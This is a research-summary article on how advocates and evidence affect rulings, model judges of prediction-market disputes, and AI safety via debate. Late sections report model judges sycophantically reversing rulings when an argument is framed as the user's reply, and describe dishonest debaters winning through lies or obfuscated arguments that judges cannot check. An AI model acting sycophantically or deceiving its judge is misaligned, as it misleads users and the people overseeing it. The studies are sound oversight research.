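The same advantage in spending lowers A's chance of winning by at least 17 percentage points in an even case but by no more than 3 in a nearly certain one. Money can therefore matter a lot in close cases even if it rarely changes the result of clear ones.

The model also predicts how much each side will spend. Let p be A's chance of winning, V the amount A stands to gain, and W the amount B stands to gain. If g is no more than 1, each side does best by spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings, which gives

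x = g·p(1 − p)·V and y = g·p(1 − p)·W.

If both sides have the same amount at stake, they spend the same, which is wasteful but leaves A's chance of winning dependent only on the merits. With m at 3 and g at 1, each side spends about 19% of the amount in dispute.

Unequal stakes lead to unequal spending. Suppose a trader with $100,000 at stake faces a thousand traders with $100 each. Both sides have the same total at stake, but if each small trader considers only their own gain, together they will spend a thousandth as much as the large trader. With g at 0.5, the small traders would win only about 9% of the time in a case they would win 75% of the time with equal spending. This is an extreme prediction, since many people will argue on Discord without being paid, but it shows how a large trader can have an advantage over a crowd with the same total at stake.

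Court records rarely show how much each side spent, so most studies compare lawyers instead of estimating g.

### Murder defendants in Philadelphia

Comparing the clients of good and bad lawyers is usually misleading, because good lawyers may attract different cases. Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, avoided this problem by using a rule that Philadelphia's courts applied to murder defendants who could not afford a lawyer. A clerk logged these defendants and assigned every fifth one to the public defender's office. Judges appointed private lawyers for the rest, and the county paid them.

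The study covered 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005. Many changed lawyers after the first assignment, often because of a conflict of interest. Only 59% of those assigned to the public defender had one at their arraignment, compared with 16% of the others. The assignment therefore changed the lawyer for about 44% of defendants, and Anderson and Heaton scaled up the differences in outcomes to account for this.

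| Outcome | Assigned an appointed lawyer | Assigned a public defender | Estimated effect of having a public defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty of any charge | 80.1% | 79.2% | −4 points (not significant) |
| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | 54.3% | −11 points |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | 19.5% | −16 points |
| Pleaded guilty | 28.1% | 38.4% | +21 points |

The estimates in the last column also adjust for differences between the defendants and their cases. They imply that public defenders reduced murder convictions by 19% and life sentences by 62%.

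The result for life sentences is much more reliable. Without the adjustments, the estimate for murder convictions falls from 11 points to 5 and is no longer statistically significant, while the one for life sentences hardly changes. The murder result also fails a correction for the number of outcomes tested. (Anderson had worked for the public defender's organization during most of the period, which the paper discloses.)

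Much of the benefit probably came from plea bargaining. Public defenders' clients were about as likely as other defendants to be convicted of something, but more of them pleaded guilty, apparently to lesser charges that did not carry a life sentence. A lawyer can greatly improve a client's result by negotiating well, without having to persuade a judge or jury.

Some evidence suggests that public defenders also have an advantage at trial. In 89 cases where one of two defendants had a public defender and the other had an appointed lawyer, 25 of the public defenders' clients were acquitted of all charges, compared with 16 of the appointed lawyers' clients. This comparison is weaker because defendants could change lawyers after the original assignment.

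Money may explain part of the difference. Appointed lawyers received a flat $2,000 to prepare for a trial and attend its first half-day. In federal murder cases where prosecutors could have sought the death penalty but had not, lawyers typically spent 436 hours preparing. A Philadelphia lawyer who prepared for that long would have earned less than $5 an hour. Public defenders were paid salaries, worked in pairs, and could use investigators and a budget for experts.

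### Lawyers in less serious cases

Differences between individual lawyers can be much smaller. Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh (2026), in *Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System*, studied 20,895 misdemeanor charges in Travis County, Texas, where a rotating list determined which of 180 lawyers got each case. They rated each lawyer by how often the lawyer's other cases ended in dismissal. The average dismissal rate was 53%, and replacing a lawyer at the 10th percentile with one at the 90th raised the chance of dismissal by 6 percentage points.

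In Texas, the lawyers who were better at getting charges dismissed had less experience on average and were less likely to have attended a top-20 law school, so a client there could easily pay more for a lawyer with stronger credentials and get a worse one. In *The Luck of the Draw*, Abrams and Yoon (2007) used random assignment among public defenders in Las Vegas and, according to Anderson and Heaton, found that each additional year of a lawyer's experience shortened sentences by 1.7%. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since getting a charge dismissed and getting a shorter sentence may require different skills.

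How the same lawyer is paid may matter more. *Is Your Lawyer a Lemon?*, by Agan, Freedman and Owens, examined why court-assigned lawyers in one large Texas jurisdiction got worse results than lawyers hired by clients. The main reasons were that the cases differed and that the same lawyers did worse when a court assigned them.

In civil cases, a lawyer's effect can depend on whether the client can get financial help outside court. Caspi and Rafkin (2024), in *Legal Assistance for Evictions*, randomly offered free lawyers to tenants in Memphis, and 307 tenants received one. Having a lawyer reduced the chance of an eviction judgment within 180 days by 23 percentage points, or 37%. After an emergency program that paid overdue rent ended, the effect shrank by about three-quarters and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The lawyers seem to have helped mostly by getting tenants the rent money,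 which left landlords less to dispute.

### How partisan lawyers look for evidence

Lawyers can also affect a ruling by changing which facts the judge sees. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, tested this with 104 first-year law students. The case involved a man who stabbed a friend during a fight and claimed self-defense. Students bought facts with points they were supposed to save, and each fact cost more than the last. Then they chose which facts to give the judge.

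Half of the students represented one of the men and earned more if he won. The other half had to help the judge reach a fair decision. The experimenters also controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student found would favor the student's side.

Partisan students searched harder than neutral ones only when the evidence was against them. Partisans facing another partisan bought an average of 27.5 facts when 25% of the facts favored them, and 17 when 75% did. Nearly all of them left out facts that hurt their side.

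When two partisans faced each other and the facts they found split 25 to 75, the facts they presented split 36 to 64. The extra searching accounts for almost all of this shift, since a quarter of 27.5 facts is about 7 and three-quarters of 17 is about 13, a split of 35 to 65. Pairs of neutral students presented facts in roughly the same balance as they had found them.

Whether this helps the judge depends on which facts the lawyers happen to find first. If early evidence misleadingly favors one side, the other side's extra searching can correct it. If the early evidence is accurate, the same searching makes a weak case look closer than it is. The experiment couldn't test which happens more often, because it had no judge to give a verdict and no correct answer. Partisan pairs did not present more distinct facts in total than neutral pairs.

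A partisan facing a neutral opponent gained however the evidence was split. An even split became 60 to 40 in the partisan's favor, and a 75 to 25 advantage became 88 to 12. The students all paid the same prices for facts, but in a real dispute the side with the weaker evidence may be unable to afford the extra search, and the correction would then disappear.

### Experts who agree with whoever hired them

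An expert witness is supposed to give the same opinion whichever side pays. Whether experts do this is hard to tell from real trials because lawyers look for experts who are likely to agree with them, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains.

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, solved this problem by deceiving the experts. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess offenders and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defense. According to Big Think, everyone scored the same four case files. The experts used two standard methods for rating how dangerous an offender is.

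Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defense, by as much as 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a gap of that size would mean that a randomly chosen prosecution expert rated the same offender as more dangerous than a randomly chosen defense expert did about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

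The experts may have been sincere. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* suggests that they may come to feel part of a team and unconsciously focus more on evidence that helps it. This is a problem for theories that rely on penalties for lying, because penalties don't deter people who believe what they are saying.

A rich client can also shop for a favorable opinion. If the client consults four unbiased experts and presents only the most helpful one, that expert's score will on average be about one standard deviation more favorable than a typical expert's. This assumes that scores are normally distributed and that the client has no duty to disclose the other three opinions. The advantage would be larger than the biggest gap Murrie and colleagues found, and a party who can afford only one expert could not match it.

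### Whether the evidence matters more

The strength of the evidence predicts verdicts much better than the choice of lawyer does. To compare their effects, the table converts the results above into odds, meaning the chance that an outcome happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

| Comparison | Favorable outcome | With weaker or no representation | With stronger representation | Odds multiplied by |
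|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia, appointed lawyer and public defender | No murder conviction | 43.5% | 54.5% | 1.6 |
| Philadelphia, appointed lawyer and public defender | No life sentence | 73.8% | 89.9% | 3.2 |
| Travis County, 10th and 90th percentile lawyers | Case dismissed | About 50% | About 56% | 1.3 |
| Memphis, no lawyer and a free lawyer | No eviction judgment | About 38% | About 61% | 2.6 |

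By comparison, the odds of conviction in the Indianapolis sexual assault trials were about nine times as high with strong evidence as with weak evidence. In the felony trials that Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues studied, the odds that a jury would convict were almost four times as high when the judge rated the strength of the evidence at 5 rather than 4.

These comparisons are rough because they come from different courts and outcomes. They may also overstate the effect of evidence, since a diligent lawyer can find a witness whom a careless one would miss, and the case will then seem to have had stronger evidence from the start. Even so, the gap is wide enough that lawyers probably don't usually matter more than evidence in deciding guilt. They have more influence over sentences and settlements, where there are more possible results to negotiate.

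### When a better advocate has the most influence

A lawyer who multiplies a client's odds by 1.6 raises an even chance of winning to about 61%, but a 90% chance only to about 93%. The Texas study offers some support for the idea that lawyers matter most in uncertain cases. Black defendants gained more than White defendants from having one of the best lawyers, and the difference came mainly from charges that are hard to prove, such as disorderly conduct. A top lawyer raised the chance of dismissal on those charges by 15 percentage points more for Black defendants than for White defendants. There was no clear difference on charges that are easier to prove, such as drug possession. This evidence is indirect because it compares the benefit for two groups instead of measuring a lawyer's total effect.

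Good lawyers can still make a difference in simple disputes. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *The Law and Economics of Lawyers*, studied former judges in China who had become lawyers. They matched loan and sales disputes that were nearly identical on paper and found that clients of former judges had win rates 8% to 23% higher than those of other clients. A party who would otherwise win half the time would therefore win 54% to 62% of the time.

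Some of the former judges' advantage came from skill, since they also did better in courts where they had never worked. They did even better in their old courts, but only when a former colleague heard the case. Their clients were therefore paying partly for a connection to the judge, which did not make the ruling more accurate.

Liu, Peng and colleagues also simulated the effect of making more lawyers this powerful. At first, judges made more errors, because powerful lawyers usually faced ordinary ones who couldn't effectively rebut their misleading arguments. Once most lawyers were powerful, they often faced each other, and their attempts to mislead largely canceled out, while judges still benefited from their better evidence and reasoning. The students' experiment fits this pattern, since a lone partisan always tilted the evidence but two partisans did not when the facts were evenly balanced.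 If the simulation is right, adding a few excellent lawyers improves rulings only when they represent people who would otherwise be outmatched.

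## Language models as judges of disputes

A language model can rule on the same dispute many times with no memory of its earlier answers, so researchers can change one detail, such as which advocate argues for each side, and see whether the ruling changes. Three studies from 2026 tested how often models match UMA's rulings, whether several models judge better than one, and how easily a better advocate sways them.

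### Matching UMA's rulings

Wen and colleagues found that models were poor at predicting disputes. They also tested whether models could settle disputes that had already begun. They had five models with web search decide each of 259 disputed Polymarket markets under Polymarket's rules. All of these markets had reached a final result. Each model answered three times about each market, and its most common answer counted.

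| Model | Matched the final result | Gave the same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

Only four markets separate the top three models, which is too few to rank them. The search version of GPT-4o gave the same answer more consistently than the ordinary version but matched fewer results, so consistency was not a sign of accuracy.

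The models may have found some of the results online. Wen and colleagues told them to use only information from before UMA's decision, but relied on that instruction to keep later pages out. A model could have seen a news report about the ruling or the Polymarket page showing which side had won. This is especially likely for famous disputes such as the one over Zelenskyy's suit. A stricter test would let models search only an archive of pages saved before the decision.

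Many of the markets were probably easy as well. UMA has said that more than 80% of disputes are about timing, while Liu and colleagues found that 54% of votes ended in "too early". A market with a "too early" ruling stays open, and its final result is often obvious once the event is over. Suppose a model matches 98% of those results. To reach 89.6% overall, it must match about 80% of the other results if timing disputes make up 54% of the total, but only 56%, barely better than a coin toss, if they make up 80%. Wen and colleagues don't report timing disputes separately from the rest, so their overall figure is weak evidence of how well models handle ambiguous wording.

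UMA's voters decide a market's outcome only after a second challenge, so some of the results may not have come from them. Wen and colleagues give "proposed, disputed, proposed, resolved" as a typical history. A market with that history was challenged only once, so its outcome came from the second proposal, which nobody challenged.

A model can also match UMA and still be wrong, because UMA makes mistakes. A model that always matched UMA would have wrongly ruled that Ukraine agreed to a mineral deal in March 2025. DeepSeek's 27 mismatches may include cases that UMA got wrong. Experts could check this by reviewing the mismatches without knowing which answer came from UMA. The formula that converts agreement between judges and juries into accuracy would not help, because a model that has read about UMA's ruling is likely to repeat any error in it.

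### Whether several models judge better than one

Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, compared models' answers with the official ones from Kalshi, an exchange that settles its own markets. The 1,189 questions came from markets that closed in or after May 2025. Kota did not select them for being disputed, so they test accuracy on ordinary questions better than on hard ones.

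Three models, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 and a small OpenAI model, read the same packet of up to ten web sources for each question. The OpenAI model is listed as GPT-5 nano in the paper's text but as GPT-4o in its results tables. Each model answered Yes or No and rated its confidence from 0 to 1. Kota combined the answers by a simple majority vote and by a vote weighted by confidence. In a separate version, the models discussed each question before voting.

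| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Always answering No | 59.0% |
| Llama alone | 81.2% |
| OpenAI model alone | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek alone | 82.4% |
| Majority vote | 82.9% |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 83.4% |
| Vote after discussion | 76.1% |

The confidence-weighted vote got only 12 more questions right than DeepSeek did alone. Kota calls the improvement statistically significant, but the published tests don't compare those two methods.

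Voting helped so little because the models tended to make the same mistakes. If each model were right 82% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority of the three would be right about 91% of the time. But the correlation between two models' errors was between 0.53 and 0.69, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means errors on exactly the same questions. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time, compared with 19% overall.

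One reason the three models made the same mistakes was that they shared the same evidence. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* that season. He did, but none of the ten sources mentioned him, so all three models answered No. The models could also misread good evidence in the same way. Another question was whether a budget law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid. The sources implied cuts of about $825 billion, but all three models answered No because no source explicitly said that the bill had become law.

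### Why discussion made the answers worse

In the discussion version, each model answered alone, read the other two models' answers and reasons, and then answered again. Its instructions were to change its answer only if it found a specific error.

Kota blames the drop in accuracy on "persuasive error propagation", in which a confident but wrong model leads a correct one to change its answer. The OpenAI model, whose errors overlapped least with the others', did worst, changing 26 right answers to wrong ones and only 16 wrong answers to right ones. DeepSeek and Llama often shared a mistake, so the OpenAI model could face two confident arguments for the same wrong answer. A model can check each step of an arithmetic argument, but ambiguous evidence may support a wrong argument almost as well as a right one.

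Such changes were too rare to explain the drop. The models changed only 88 of their 3,567 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. The vote after discussion got 81 fewer questions right than the simple majority vote without discussion. Even if each of the 45 harmful changes had turned a correct majority into a wrong one, they would account for little more than half of that gap.

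Most of the loss in accuracy came before the models had read one another's answers. Reversing the 88 changes gives a first-round accuracy of about 75% for the OpenAI model and 76% for the other two, which is 5 to 7 percentage points below what the same models scored alone. Kota describes the first round as identical to the version without discussion, but the published prompts differ. The discussion version included an instruction to answer "based only on the evidence provided", which may have made the models more likely to answer No when the sources did not confirm an event. The experiment shows that this kind of discussion didn't help, but it is weak evidence that discussion did much harm.

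### Settling only the confident, unanimous cases

Disagreement among the models that voted without discussion was a useful warning of error.

| Models' answers | Questions | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, high average confidence | 563 | 97.9% |
| Unanimous, lower average confidence | 415 | 75.4% |
| Split two to one | 211 | 57.8% |

Kota proposes settling only the first group, 47% of the questions, automatically and sending the rest to people. "High" means confidence above 0.91, the median for the same 1,189 questions, so accuracy could differ somewhat on a new set.

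The rule would still make 12 errors in 563 answers, which is too many for a proposer at UMA. At that accuracy (97.9%), a proposer with a $750 bond and a $2 reward would lose about $14 per proposal on average if someone successfully challenged every error. The people on UMA's first list of approved proposers were right 99.7% of the time. The rule would probably also save UMA's voters little work, because the ambiguous cases that reach them are the ones most likely to divide the models or lower their confidence.

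### How much a better advocate sways a model

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measures persuadability, a judge's tendency to side with the better advocate regardless of the merits. The study used 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Since competent judges had supported both sides, the cases had no agreed right answer.

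Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Suttle and Lillis then tested 20 judges, some of which were the same model with different settings. Each judge ruled on the same 1,200 pairs of arguments, for a total of 24,000 rulings.

The advocates' sides were random, which separates the effect of their arguments from the merits of the case. Suppose a judge always rules for the employer in a dispute over a dismissal. Each advocate represents the employer about half of the time, so each wins about half of its cases. If one advocate wins 75% of the time, the merits cannot explain it, and the judge must be responding to something in the arguments. Suttle and Lillis measure how far the result is from an even split. If two advocates win m₁ and m₂ of n rulings against each other, the judge's persuadability is

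|m₁ − m₂| / 2n,

which is 0.25 for a split of 75 to 25.

Every judge was persuadable to some extent. In a typical pairing, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate, GPT-5.1, beat the weakest, GPT-4o, between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

There is no comparable figure for human judges. To get one, researchers would need many judges to decide the same case with the advocates randomly swapped, because a judge who had already heard the case would remember it. Suttle (2026) points out in *Judge Dread?* that this would require experimenting on judges. The random assignment of lawyers in Philadelphia came close, but it changed only the defense lawyer, and each case was different.

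Replacing the weakest advocate with the strongest would multiply the odds of winning by between 1.7 and more than 9 for a party that otherwise had an even chance. As a rough comparison, having a public defender in Philadelphia multiplied the odds of avoiding a murder conviction by 1.6. This doesn't show that models are easier to sway than people, because Suttle and Lillis deliberately chose close cases, where advocates matter most, and advocates of different ability. The 24,000 rulings cover only 15 cases, so another set of cases could give quite different results.

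A better advocate may deserve to win if it finds a legal point that the other side missed. Suttle and Lillis tested whether legal content mattered by having two of the advocates argue against copies of themselves, with one copy given a summary of the arguments from the real case. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, with win rates of only 51% to 68%. Legal content had some effect, but the experiment can't show how much of the stronger advocates' success came from content and how much from style.

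Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments. Both rated GPT-5.1 the most persuasive, as the model judges did, but neither put GPT-4o last. The graduates agreed on only 100 pairs, little more than the 90 expected by chance, so their ratings are a weak standard for judging the models.

### When resistance to persuasion is a bad sign

A judge that seems hard to persuade may have a firm view of the case, or it may be unable to tell a good argument from a bad one. Suttle and Lillis ran two further tests to distinguish these possibilities. In one, they reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. In the other, a judge first ruled without arguments, then received one argument for the side it had ruled against.

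| Judge | Strongest advocate beats weakest | Ruling changes when the order is reversed | Ruling changes after one opposing argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, no reasoning | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

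(The last two columns for Gemini come from version 3.1, because the earlier version was no longer available.)

GPT-5 nano looked like the hardest judge to persuade, but it changed its ruling more often than chance would predict when the order of the two sides was reversed, and in 82% of cases after a single opposing argument. Its apparent resistance probably came from an inability to compare the two sides. Gemini was almost as hard to persuade and much steadier in the other tests, so its resistance probably reflected a consistent assessment of the case.

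Even Gemini's ruling depended on the order of the arguments in about one trial in nine. Anyone using a model as a judge could run each case in both orders and send it to a person if the rulings differ. This would catch errors caused by the order, but not errors caused by one side having a better advocate, because that side would argue better in either order.

Claude changed its ruling in 11% of cases when given one opposing argument, but in 55% when the prompt also included its original ruling and presented the argument as the user's reply. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. The problem largely disappears when two parties argue, because there is no single user to agree with. Presenting both sides can therefore improve a model's rulings even if the second side adds no new facts.

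### AI tools at UMA, Kleros and the American Arbitration Association

UMA has tested AI as a proposer of answers, but not as the final judge. Its Optimistic Truth Bot, which began running in March 2025, publishes its own recommendation on X after a person proposes an answer on Polymarket. According to UMA (2025), the bot fetches prices and sports scores directly from data services and searches the web for most other questions. Another part of the system checks each answer and can trigger a new attempt. If the result is "too early", the bot waits five minutes and tries again.

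UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here's How* (2025) reported that its bot was about 95% accurate when early or ambiguous cases were excluded, and about 78% accurate across all markets. The second figure is more relevant to disputes, which are mostly early or ambiguous. Both figures date from June 2025 and may no longer be current. At that time, the bot made no official proposals and had no money at risk. UMA's stated aim was a system in which "AI proposes and humans decide".

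The bot also relies on traders to check its own answers, marking an answer as unsafe if Polymarket's price implies at least an 85% chance of the opposite result. This can catch a faulty sports score, but the price in a disputed market mainly reflects how traders expect UMA to rule. In the market on Strategy's bitcoin sale, No eventually traded at 99.7 cents. The bot would have marked a Yes answer as unsafe at that price, however well the company's filing supported it.

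Kleros still uses human jurors, but its staff have tested language models on cases those jurors had decided. *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, a Wolters Kluwer article by Kleros's founder and two colleagues, describes 99 disputes between customers and Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange. The models received the same rules as the jurors. Claude Opus 4.7 came closer to the jurors' results, ruling for the customer in 14 cases, while ChatGPT 5.5 did so in 3.

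The next version of Claude, Opus 4.8, agreed with Opus 4.7 in 89% of the cases, but this means little, since a judge that always ruled for Lemon would have agreed with Opus 4.7 in 86%. Customers' wins fell from 14 to 5. In one case, a customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card that had been inactive since 2022, and Lemon had no evidence that the customer had authorized the payment. The older version treated this as strong evidence of fraud, while the newer one ruled that the customer had not proved the claim. Both positions are defensible, but a company that could choose the model would have an obvious reason to choose the newer one.

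The article suggests using panels of models, perhaps dozens, to average out their leanings. Kota's results suggest that this would help less than hoped, because models often make the same mistakes. A larger panel would also not remove a leaning that most models share, such as a strict view of what customers must prove.

The American Arbitration Association offers an AI arbitrator for real cases. The association and its international division announced in November that the tool handles two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone, if both parties agree to use it (AAA-ICDR, 2025). The association trained it on past construction awards. The parties first check that the tool has understood their submissions. A human arbitrator then reviews its decision, revises it if necessary and issues the award. The association planned to expand to other industries and larger claims, but Faegre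 Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* (2026) reported in February that the association still used the tool only for construction disputes decided on documents.

The protection the human arbitrator provides depends on how independently they review the case. Suttle quotes the association's chief technology officer as saying the idea is to "let the AI lead" while a person validates the result. Kota cites an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. An arbitrator who starts from a well-written draft award may have the same problem. The association could test this by having some arbitrators decide the case before seeing the draft and comparing their awards with those of arbitrators who see it first.

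## AI debate and how well its judges do

An arbitrator who reviews an AI's draft award hears from only one AI. AI debate adds a second one, which argues against the first.

### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. The simplest version has five steps:

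1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The systems take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
5. One system's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each to win more often.

After training, users need only the answer from step 2. The debates exist to influence which answers the systems learn to give.

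The paper's example is a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge sees only the line of argument that both debaters considered decisive, not a full comparison of the two places. If Alice switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would lose, because Bali would still have beaten her first answer.

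AI debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a false story consistent with every fact the opponent might mention, while the opponent needs to find only one contradiction. Irving and colleagues tried this informally with photographs that the judge could not see. A debater who called a cat a dog had to explain away its green eye as a blade of grass, and then why there was no green above or below it. If lying is always this difficult, both debaters do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Experiments are needed to test whether lying is that difficult in a given setting.

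A mathematical version of debate shows how much a limited judge could learn. Suppose Alice gives the wrong number of primes below a trillion. She must also say how many are in the lower half of the range. At least one half must then have a wrong count, so Bob names a half that does, and Alice divides it again. After about 40 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. If the debaters are perfect and the judge makes no mistakes, a judge who can do only quick calculations could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

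Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a program that had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels. The program was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. It was right 88.9% of the time when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels and the dishonest one had to commit to one false digit in advance. Without that commitment, accuracy was 74.4%. Like the parties in Milgrom and Roberts's model, the debaters could choose what to show but could not fake it.

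### What debate requires of the judge

The judge has to understand the last point in dispute. Debaters might narrow a disagreement about a several-thousand-page proof to one line, but that line may contain terms the judge has never seen. The judge must also let that point decide the debate, even if the losing side made a more moving argument elsewhere.

People may not judge this way. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion already seems true. They suggested that if judges are good enough, debate would be limited mainly by the debaters' skill, but they did not know whether people are good enough. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) adds that telling the truth may be easier than lying only where statements are easy to check, and that people may be unable to judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion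 and deception.

Some disputes don't reduce to a simple point that a judge can check. A debate about whether Zelenskyy wore a suit would soon narrow to what "suit" means, and the judge couldn't look up the answer.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A dishonest debater can also win with an argument that both sides know is wrong but in which neither can find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem and illustrates it with prime numbers.

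Suppose Alice claims that a thousand-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that the number is not prime without revealing its factors, so both debaters know Alice is wrong. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. At least one of these ten claims is false, but to find it Bob would have to factor the number, which no known method can do in a reasonable time. If he guesses, Alice divides the range he picks into ten more, and he soon picks a range that contains no factor. In this case, Bob could show the judge the quick test. The problem is more serious for questions without such a test, where a debater may have good reason to distrust an argument but no way to prove it wrong.

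In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, still breaks her argument into smaller claims, but Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the false one. He instead estimates the probability that each claim is true, and does the same for different combinations of claims. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and she earns points only if she is right. They repeat this with the claim she picked until the remaining question is simple enough for a person to answer.

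Suppose exactly one of Alice's ten claims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that each claim has a 90% chance of being true but that they can't all be true. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she uses the same trick in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point. She gains almost nothing by challenging him, and her argument fails.

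This protection also lets Bob defeat some correct arguments by doubting many of their parts. An honest Alice can count on winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the individual claims cannot greatly change the conclusion. If an argument has ten steps that must all hold, and each has a 2% chance of being wrong, the conclusion could fail up to 20% of the time. An argument based on many separate studies is more stable. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug say it works, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to eliminate the majority. If each has a 2% chance of being wrong, the conclusion would fail at most 8% of the time.

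Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can keep a dishonest Alice from winning without using much more computing power than she does. However, their upper bound on the computing power he needs grows about eightfold with each claim added to a round, so the method suits arguments that split into a few parts at a time. The proof also assumes that the human judge answers the final question correctly, so it doesn't cover cases where the judge gets that question wrong. A July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier draft.

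### Early experiments with hidden texts

The first clear gains came from experiments in which the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) found that human judges answering questions about long passages they had not seen did better after debate than after consultancy. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) found similar gains for both human and AI judges when the debaters were AIs, and judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive.

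The advantage shrank when judges could read the passage themselves. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested weak AI judges on mathematics, programming and logic questions, which often involved no text hidden from the judge. Debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Much of the earlier gain may therefore have come from debaters quoting useful passages. This helps judges, but it doesn't show that they can follow reasoning beyond their own ability.

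### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested 68 judges for belief bias. Half accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half were skeptical of it. The judges rated claims as true or false, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. They then questioned either two debaters or one consultant and rated the claim again. The debaters and the consultant were GPT-4o with access to relevant sources. There were 448 debates and 448 consultations.

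| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Accepted the consensus | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups by about 7 percentage points. Among people who accepted the consensus, it had a 15-point advantage over consultancy, but that gap comes as much from consultancy making them worse as from debate making them better.

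Consultancy did badly because the consultant argued for a randomly assigned answer. When it argued against the answer a person already held, it changed their mind about half the time if they had been right and about three-quarters of the time if they had been wrong. So people could tell good arguments from bad ones to some extent, but a single confident adviser still misled many of them.

Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, on which lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always reporting 50% confidence would score 0.25, so judges' confidence was only slightly informative after debate and worse than uninformative after consultancy.

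### Why 57.6% is close to guessing

The largest recent study with human judges found a bigger improvement but a lower final accuracy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people in total. The topics were scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as "mirror life", hypothetical organisms made from mirror images of natural molecules.

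Judges chose between a true statement and a false one, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. For example, a person who thinks supersonic passenger planes never existed is likely to believe a false statement about how the United States regulated them.

The numbers of people and groups in the table are estimates that fit the published percentages.

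| What judges did | Number | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Questioned a consultant | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate and voted | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate and voted, with confident votes counting more | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% |

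People chose between two statements, so guessing would be right half the time. With 92 people, the margin of error around 57.6% runs from about 47% to 68%, which includes 50%. Confusion could also explain part of the gain. If the debate had confused everyone into guessing, accuracy would still have risen from 41.3% to 50%, more than half of the improvement.

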